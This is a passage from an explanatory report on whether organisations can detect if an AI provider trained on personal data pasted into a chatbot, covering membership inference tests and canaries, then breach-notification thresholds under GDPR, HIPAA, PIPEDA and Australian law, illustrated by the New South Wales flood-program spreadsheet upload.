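Here L is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. A higher score means the model predicted the text better. A standard letter is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the text was in the training data. Stronger tests also use reference models, some trained on the text and some not, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

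Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text that was not in the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on open models with up to 12 billion weights. Except on computer code, none reached an AUC of 0.6. They attribute some earlier, much better results to comparing older training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, which let a test succeed by telling old text from new. Changing a few words of a training text also made the tests fail. This is a problem for the insurer, because a provider that filters out names before training would have trained on text slightly different from the insurer's files.

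Those tests might have been weak because they used few or no reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) checked this with a test that used more than 4,000 reference models. Under realistic training conditions, even this test stayed below an AUC of 0.7. In one experiment, half the candidate texts were training texts. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked as most likely to be training texts, 713 were and 287 were not.

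In the same experiment, extracting even the easiest of the texts correctly identified as training data would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So even if a test correctly showed that a provider had trained on the claim file, the insurer couldn't conclude that a stranger could extract details of the client's injury from the model.

User chats might be easier to detect than web pages, because fine-tuning may pass them through the model several times. Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, most tests on fine-tuned models caught only about 1% to 3% of the training texts, and the best caught 7.5%.

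### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider trained on the claim file. It runs a test that catches 2% of training texts and raises false alarms on 1% of others, and the alarm goes off. The chance that the provider trained on the file is now:

(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.002 / 0.011 ≈ 18%

Of 1,000 such files, 100 would have been in the training data and 900 would not. The test would flag two of the 100 and nine of the 900, so most of the flagged files would not have been in the training data. If the test doesn't flag a file, the chance that it was in the training data falls only from 10% to 9.9%, which is too small a change for the insurer to reassure a client.

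The starting estimate affects the conclusion more than the test does. If the file went through a business account whose contract forbids training, 0.1% might be a fairer starting estimate, and the same alarm would raise it to only 0.2%. If the clerk used a private account with training switched on, the insurer should consider training a serious possibility even before running the test. Checking the account's settings is easy and would give the insurer more information than the test.

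The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that for a commercial model nobody outside the company can know it. A false alarm is a suspicious result that the model would have given even if it had not been trained on the text. Measuring the rate would require retraining the model without the text, probably many times, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money to do that.

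To test whether a model was trained on a text, testers compare that text with others the model is unlikely to have been trained on. Zhang and colleagues find problems with each kind of comparison. Text written after the model's training ended differs from older text in topic and style. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but other people discuss and quote the published version. Zhang and colleagues suppose, for example, that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign that name a higher probability than the rejected alternatives, because its training data would include other writing about the books.

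Part of this objection doesn't apply to the insurer, because people don't publish web pages about a claim file. The insurer could compare the file with similar ones that never left the office, but the clerk didn't choose the file at random. People may paste long, complicated cases because they are tedious to summarise, so a difference in the scores might reflect only the length and complexity of the file. The insurer would find it hard to persuade a court that this possibility was negligible.

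*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests do work on large models if the tester combines many documents. An insurer whose staff had pasted thousands of claim files into the same service might therefore learn that the provider had probably trained on some of them, but not whether it had used Mrs Jansen's file.

### Planted strings

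Zhang and colleagues describe a sounder method, which requires preparation. The insurer plants a canary, a random string that exists nowhere else, in a document before anybody pastes it. It draws the string from a list of, say, 1,000 equally likely ones and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it checks how probable the model finds each string. If the model never met the canary, the chosen string is no more special than the rest, so the chance that it comes first is at most 1 in 1,000. In general:

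false-alarm rate ≤ k / N

The tester reports a detection if the canary ranks among the top k of the N strings on the list. If the canary ranks first among 1,000 strings, p = 0.001. The test doesn't require retraining the model, because the insurer knows exactly how it randomly chose the canary.

The probability that the provider trained on the data depends on more than the p-value. It also depends on how likely training seemed beforehand and how often the test catches real cases. If the insurer again starts from 10% and the test would catch half of all real cases, a first place would raise the probability of training to about 98%. If the test would catch only 2% of them, the probability would be about 69%. The insurer must also decide in advance which canary it will test. If it plants 20 and reports whichever does best, the chance that at least one comes first by luck is about 2%.

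A real claim number could serve the same purpose if the insurer assigned its numbers at random. But most claim numbers probably run in sequence, and a provider's filter is likely to remove anything that looks like a reference number. An invented sentence with randomly chosen words might be more likely to get through.

Researchers often express the canary's rank as its exposure:

exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(r)

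In this formula, r is the canary's rank and N is the number of possible codes. With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, rank 1 gives the maximum exposure of about 13.29, rank 100 gives about 6.64, and rank 5,000 gives 1. Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value, r / N. It doesn't measure how easily someone could make the model produce the code, because a string can rank first among 10,000 very unlikely strings and still be very unlikely.

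### Why a planted string can leave no trace

A high rank is good evidence that a model was trained on the data, though a low rank is poor evidence that it wasn't. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, planted codes in the data used to fine-tune several open models. Each example trained the model to write a reply containing the code. In some examples the code also appeared in the user's message, and in others the researchers blacked it out there.

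When the code was missing from the message, the model had to learn it. On a data set of bank customers' questions, the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by the time each code had appeared 16 times. When the code was visible in the message, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy whatever code was in the message instead of memorising particular ones.

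A clerk's chat resembles the visible case, because the claim number is in the pasted file and the summary repeats it. In this kind of training the provider adjusts the model only on how well it predicts the reply, so a canary hidden in the file might leave no measurable trace even if the provider trained on the chat. This helps protect the client's privacy but makes the insurer's test less reliable. A customer might do better by writing the code in a disguised form, such as binary, and asking the model to convert it, because codes given in binary generally left a trace of intermediate strength.

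Exposure also depends on conditions outside the insurer's control. In one experiment with a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times early in training had a median exposure of 3.68, while those that appeared eight times late in training reached the maximum. When the learning rate decreased over time, the late codes had a median exposure of only 1.32. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 on their own but reached the maximum when the data also included more frequent codes. The insurer can't know the provider's training schedule or what other customers have planted.

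Training on ratings is even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues simulated it 100 times with small models, and ordinary text canaries did little better than chance (AUC 0.54). They then tried a behavioural canary, in which the tester puts an unusual marker in some documents and gives good ratings to replies with an odd feature, such as a particular row of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce that feature when the marker appears in its input.

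This method caught 67% of the rule-breaking models in one set of experiments and 60% in another, with false alarms on 10% of the compliant ones. If an organisation initially put the chance that its provider had broken its promise at 10%, an alarm would raise that to about 43%, assuming the 67% detection rate. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal collapsed when their share fell below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues consider 1% attainable because some published data sets of this kind contain only tens of thousands of conversations. A large provider with many millions of users could have far more conversations to choose from, and its filters might remove strange ones. The method tests whether the provider uses customers' documents at all, so it can't show whether a particular client's file was used.

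Planted signals are more likely to work in published text, which the owner can mark thoroughly before companies collect it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes hidden canaries with a controlled false-alarm rate and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. A newspaper might use them to show that a company trained on its articles. An insurer could mark its document templates similarly, but its files would reach the provider only in scattered pastes.

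### What closed models withhold

The rank test needs the model's probability for every string on the list. With an open model, the tester can calculate these directly. Commercial services typically return only the generated text (Yi and Li, 2026, *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*), but Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google offer token probabilities through some of their APIs, though availability varies by model and may shrink. The ordinary chat window doesn't show them.

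A tester can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the model for the next word many times and counting the answers. To rank all 10,000 four-digit codes digit by digit, the tester would have to sample the next digit after 1,111 different beginnings. At 100 tries each, that takes 111,100 requests, and sampling noise would still hide small differences between codes. The method doesn't work for long random strings, because the model may never produce any of the candidates, in which case they all tie at zero.

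Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, used repeated sampling to infer whether texts were in the training data of three commercial models. Their test identified 67% of the training texts for GPT-5-Chat, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. This is the strongest result against commercial models among these studies, and it cost less than $300 per model. However, testing 240 short passages from a public benchmark took about 240,000 requests, and such passages may have appeared in the training data many times.

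The method also needs some examples known to be in the training data and others known to be outside it. When Niu and colleagues used correctly labelled examples from a different field, the AUC on one open model fell from about 0.85 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. An insurer would need other insurance claims that it knew the provider had trained on, and with those it would have little need for the test. Artificial examples gave a better AUC of 0.75.

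To check whether a model was trained on a 1,000-word claim file, the insurer would have to send about 30,000 requests at the same settings. Each request includes the text before the word being tested, so many would contain most of the file. Doing this through a consumer account would repeat the clerk's mistake on a much larger scale. The insurer would need a business account that forbids training, because otherwise the test might put the file into the next model.

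Providers can also make testing harder. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that uses only generated text and found newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o more resistant to it. A test in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) needs few requests but requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply. Some providers no longer allow this in their newer models. That restriction probably also protects the client, because writing the start of a reply is a convenient way to make a model continue a memorised text.

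## Deciding whether to report when the facts cannot be known

An insurer may never learn whether anyone at the provider read the claim file or whether the provider trained a model on it. If pasting the file was a breach, the insurer must still decide whether to tell the regulator and the client, often within days. The decision depends on how likely the client is to suffer harm and how bad the harm would be. Breach laws differ on what an organisation must do when it can't work this out.

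### Thresholds and deadlines

A notification threshold is the level of risk above which an organisation must report a breach.

| Law | When to tell the regulator | When to tell the people affected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | Regulator: 72 hours from awareness, where feasible. People: without undue delay |
| HIPAA (US health data) | Unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data were compromised | Same test | People: at most 60 days from discovery. Regulator: at the same time if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise after the end of the year |
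| PIPEDA (Canada) | If there is a real risk of significant harm | Same test | As soon as feasible |
| Privacy Act (Australia) | If serious harm is likely and the organisation hasn't prevented it | Same test | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |

Under the GDPR, an insurer that knows nothing about what happened at the provider can't easily show that a risk is unlikely, so it should normally notify the regulator. The EDPB also advises organisations in doubt to notify. HIPAA is stricter, because the hospital has to prove that it didn't need to notify anyone. Canadian companies must report only if they have reason to think there is a real risk of harm, and Australian companies only if they have reason to think harm is likely. Companies in both countries therefore tend not to have to report when facts are missing, although an Australian company that suspects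 a reportable breach has to investigate it.

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts when the organisation is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB allows a short investigation first, but the period can start before the insurer knows what the provider did, or even whose data the clerk pasted. HIPAA's 60 days run from the day any member of staff, other than the person responsible, knew of the breach or should have known, which can be earlier than managers expect. In the Victorian child protection case, colleagues had apparently watched the worker enter clients' names, so under HIPAA's rule the period might have started months before the department's lawyer questioned the report.

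### When the recipient is trustworthy

A breach may not have to be reported to the regulator if the data went to what the EDPB calls a trusted recipient, such as a regular supplier. Harm may be unlikely enough if the organisation can count on the supplier to return or destroy the file on request.

A well-known model provider doesn't fit neatly into the EDPB's idea of a trusted recipient. The supplier in the EDPB's example is trusted to do nothing with the file, but a consumer chatbot's terms entitle the provider to store the file, show it to reviewers and perhaps train on it. The provider could therefore keep its promises and still do what the insurer fears. Trusting the provider's intentions also doesn't rule out accidents such as the March 2023 fault, which showed users one another's chat titles.

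### The New South Wales spreadsheet

After floods in 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales set up the Resilient Homes Program to buy back, rebuild or raise homes in danger of flooding. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor for the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' details to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

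The contractor had downloaded the file from one of the program's databases and used a personal ChatGPT account, which broke government IT policy. The authority's monitoring detected the file, but the authority struggled to establish what it contained. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports testimony to a parliamentary hearing that the contractor at first supplied the wrong files, so officials had to ask several times. Forensic analysts then worked through the rows. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, was formally told on 7 July, and the public was told in October.

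The NSW Reconstruction Authority first estimated, in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. The final count was 2,031. By then the agency knew that the file contained names, addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances. The file had no bank details and no passport, driver's licence, tax or Medicare numbers, which limited the scope for identity fraud.

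The authority could not see what OpenAI had done with the file. Its notices mention no answer from OpenAI about storage, human review or training, and they don't give the contractor's training setting. The state's cybersecurity agency searched the internet and the dark web for the data and found nothing. That is evidence that nobody had published the spreadsheet, but the search would have found nothing whether OpenAI had erased the file within a month or trained a model on it. The authority also said it had no evidence of access by a third party, but iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* points out that such access would be hard to detect in a public AI tool.

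The authority first said it could not rule out public exposure, and later said it believed the risk of misuse was low. The later judgement is reasonable, mainly because the recipient was a company with no obvious motive to misuse flood victims' details.

It reported the breach to the state's Privacy Commissioner and arranged an e-mail to everyone in the program and a separate notification to those whose data were in the file. The state's privacy law for public agencies, like the federal law, sets the reporting threshold at likely serious harm. A low risk of misuse is hard to reconcile with that threshold. The authority may have thought the health details could cause serious harm in some other way, or it may have reported out of caution, but its notices don't make clear which.

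### How each law would treat the spreadsheet

The other laws wouldn't apply to an Australian housing agency, but the same facts could easily arise at an organisation that they do cover.

Under the GDPR, a European agency in this position would have to notify its regulator. It couldn't show that a risk was unlikely, because health data on 2,031 people was in a private account and the agency had no contract with the provider. The deadline would probably have passed long before the analysts finished, but the agency could have given a rough number first and corrected it later, as the authority did in public.

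It is less clear whether the agency would have to tell the applicants. A risk counts as high based on both the severity and the likelihood of harm, and here the harm could be serious but was unlikely. A regulator would probably still expect the agency to send letters, because each row linked an identifiable person to private details, but the agency could make a reasonable case against sending them. If it did have to send them, it would struggle to defend waiting until October.

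**HIPAA.** An American hospital with this spreadsheet would have to work through four factors:

1. The data were sensitive and easy to link to people, which counts against the hospital.
2. The recipient was a company with its own security and privacy terms, but it had made no promise to the hospital. This helps a little.
3. OpenAI had acquired the file. Nobody outside the company could say whether anyone had viewed it.
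4. The hospital had no assurance from OpenAI that would reduce the risk.

HHS has used the example of a stolen laptop that a hospital recovers, where forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files. A hospital can't examine OpenAI's servers in the same way, so it couldn't rebut the presumption and would have to notify all 2,031 people. With that many people, it would also have to tell HHS at the same time, and the news media if more than 500 of them lived in one state. Even if the hospital discovered the breach only on 7 July, the 60 days would have ended in early September.

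**PIPEDA.** A Canadian company would weigh the sensitivity of the data and the probability of misuse. "Significant harm" includes humiliation and damage to reputation or relationships as well as financial loss, so the lack of bank details matters less than it might seem. A risk can also be "real" when harm is far from likely. The company should probably report, though it would have a better argument for not reporting than a European agency would. Either way, it would have to keep a record of the breach for two years.

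The case for compulsory reporting is weakest under Australia's Privacy Act. The federal regulator takes "likely" to mean that serious harm is more probable than not, and few people would put that chance above 50% for this upload.

The number of people complicates that, because the test is whether serious harm is likely to *any* of them. Suppose each of the 2,031 applicants had a separate one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm. The chance that at least one would suffer it is then:

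1 − 0.999^2,031 ≈ 87%

But the applicants' chances of harm aren't separate if the harm could come only from a leak at OpenAI, because a leak would expose the whole spreadsheet at once. If the chance of a leak is one in 1,000, the chance that anybody is harmed is at most one in 1,000, however many rows the file has. A larger file makes a leak worse but not more likely. A long spreadsheet is therefore not proof that harm is likely, although it is a good reason to be careful in doubtful cases.

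### Changing one fact at a time

If the authority had approved a business service for this kind of data and the contractor had used it, there would probably have been nothing to report. A hospital would also need a business associate agreement with the provider. If the authority had approved the service but not for applicants' data, a regulator might still find a breach, but the authority could order deletion and would have a strong case that harm was unlikely. If its plan let it export conversations, the authority could also have retrieved the spreadsheet without asking the contractor for it.

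The decision is harder when the authority has a contract with OpenAI but the contractor uses a personal account, which the contract doesn't cover. The authority could still argue that OpenAI is a trusted recipient. That might be enough to avoid notifying a European regulator about one client's address, but it would be unwise to rely on it for the health details of 2,031 people unless OpenAI had confirmed in writing what had happened to the file.

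**If training had been switched off**, a later model could not reproduce the data, but that was already unlikely. OpenAI would still have stored the file and might have had someone review it. None of the four outcomes would clearly change, though a European agency would have a slightly better case for not writing to the applicants.

The setting at the time of an upload is also hard to prove later. A screenshot taken in July does not show what the setting was in March, when the upload happened.

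Confirmed deletion has the most effect in Australia, where an organisation needn't report if it acts before any serious harm occurs and its action makes such harm unlikely. In Canada deletion reduces the probability of misuse, and under HIPAA it counts towards the fourth factor. In Europe it could bring a small breach below the reporting threshold. Deletion works much better on the day of the upload than six months later, because it can't undo anything that happened to the file in between.

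In this case, a confirmation of deletion might have been wrong because of the US order of May 2025 to preserve deleted consumer chats. Australian accounts were not among those later exempted, so if the contractor had deleted the chat after about mid-April, the spreadsheet would probably have been preserved. The contractor could have shown the authority an empty chat history in July when OpenAI might still have held the file. An organisation that relies on deletion should therefore check that the chat has disappeared and also ask the provider whether any legal duty requires it to keep the data.

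### Europe's plan to raise the threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Organisations must currently notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to pose a risk. Under the proposal, they would have to notify only when a high risk is likely, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025).

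The extra day would make little difference when someone has pasted data into a chatbot, since the provider is unlikely to answer detailed questions within four days either. The higher threshold would matter much more. An insurer that can't find out what the provider did must generally report today, but under the proposal it could often decide not to, because it would have no facts pointing to a likely high risk. A European agency facing the New South Wales case might then tell neither the regulator nor the applicants if it thought misuse was unlikely.

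The organisation would still have to assess and record the breach. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, keeps both duties. It would also require the EDPB to publish common lists of circumstances that do and don't make a high risk likely, and to review them at least every three years. An entry on health data in consumer chatbots would remove much of the guesswork for employers.

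None of this is law yet, so the 72 hours and the lower threshold still apply. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that it includes the 96 hours. Talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two of the Parliament's committees produced a joint draft in June, but in December *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest party group was split.

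### Should organisations report every paste?

Under a rule like OVIC's, public bodies report every such paste, whatever the harm. The main argument for this rule is that an organisation with few facts and a stake in the answer is a poor judge of the risk.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the Dutch regulator's review of the breaches reported in 2025, describes an IT company that had too few logs to establish what a ransomware attacker had stolen, so it relied on what the attacker said. Some of its customers wrongly concluded that their data were safe, until the regulator made the company correct what it had told them. The regulator says an organisation in doubt about the type or size of a cyberattack should assume the worst.

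Applying that rule in full to data pasted into a chatbot would exaggerate the danger, because a model provider is not an extortionist. But an insurer that reports the incident at least lets someone else check its reasoning. Regulators also learn from reports what is happening across many offices, and the Dutch warning about chatbots came out of several such reports. Reports rarely lead to punishment. The Dutch review mentions one organisation that was fined in 2025 after a breach investigation, and there were 39,407 notifications that year.

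That total is also the best argument against reporting everything. About 64% of the notifications, 25,189, concerned letters, and 4,245 concerned e-mails. The review has no category for chatbots and does not count cases involving them. Its chapter on AI is about criminals who use the technology for phishing. The few dozen chatbot cases known from 2025 would make up at most about 0.25% of the total, and some may be among the 4,074 notifications listed as "other".

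The Netherlands has roughly eight million employees, and about half of those surveyed use private AI accounts for work at least sometimes. If only one in a hundred of those users pasted somebody's personal data into a chatbot once a year, and every case were reported to the regulator, chatbots alone would produce about 39,000 notifications, as many as all other causes together. Inspectors would then have little time for each report. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, but not an extravagant one.

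Reporting also takes up the organisation's time. According to slides from the Council of the EU on cybersecurity incidents, 82% of organisations in one survey had to notify more than one authority, and companies concentrate on the paperwork instead of the incident. This is less of a problem for an insurer with one pasted file than for a company under attack. More seriously, the clerk who expects a formal report may say nothing about the file, and the employer that expects to file hundreds of reports may decide not to monitor chatbot use.

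Telling the people affected raises a separate problem, because they can do so little. The New South Wales authority advised applicants to check their bank statements, use two-step authentication and watch out for scams. Those steps are sensible after a theft, but they don't help anyone get data back from OpenAI. Some victims of other breaches have told the Dutch regulator that they were warned about fraud but didn't know what else they could do. A letter can also cause distress over a harm that never happens. The EDPB says the threshold for telling people is higher partly to spare them too many notices.

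These objections mostly concern letters to clients and are weaker against a short report to a regulator. A client can sometimes still act on a letter, for example by objecting to training or warning a relative named in the file. With health or child protection records, she has a strong interest in knowing even if she can do nothing. For an address in a single chat that the clerk deleted the same day, an entry in the insurer's breach record may be enough.

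Regulators could also make routine breaches easier to report. Since 2024 the Dutch regulator has let more organisations report several breaches in one bulk notification, which they mostly use for misdirected letters. A similar periodic report for minor cases of personal data pasted into chatbots would give the regulator the figures it lacks without tens of thousands of separate forms. Serious cases would still need prompt individual reports.
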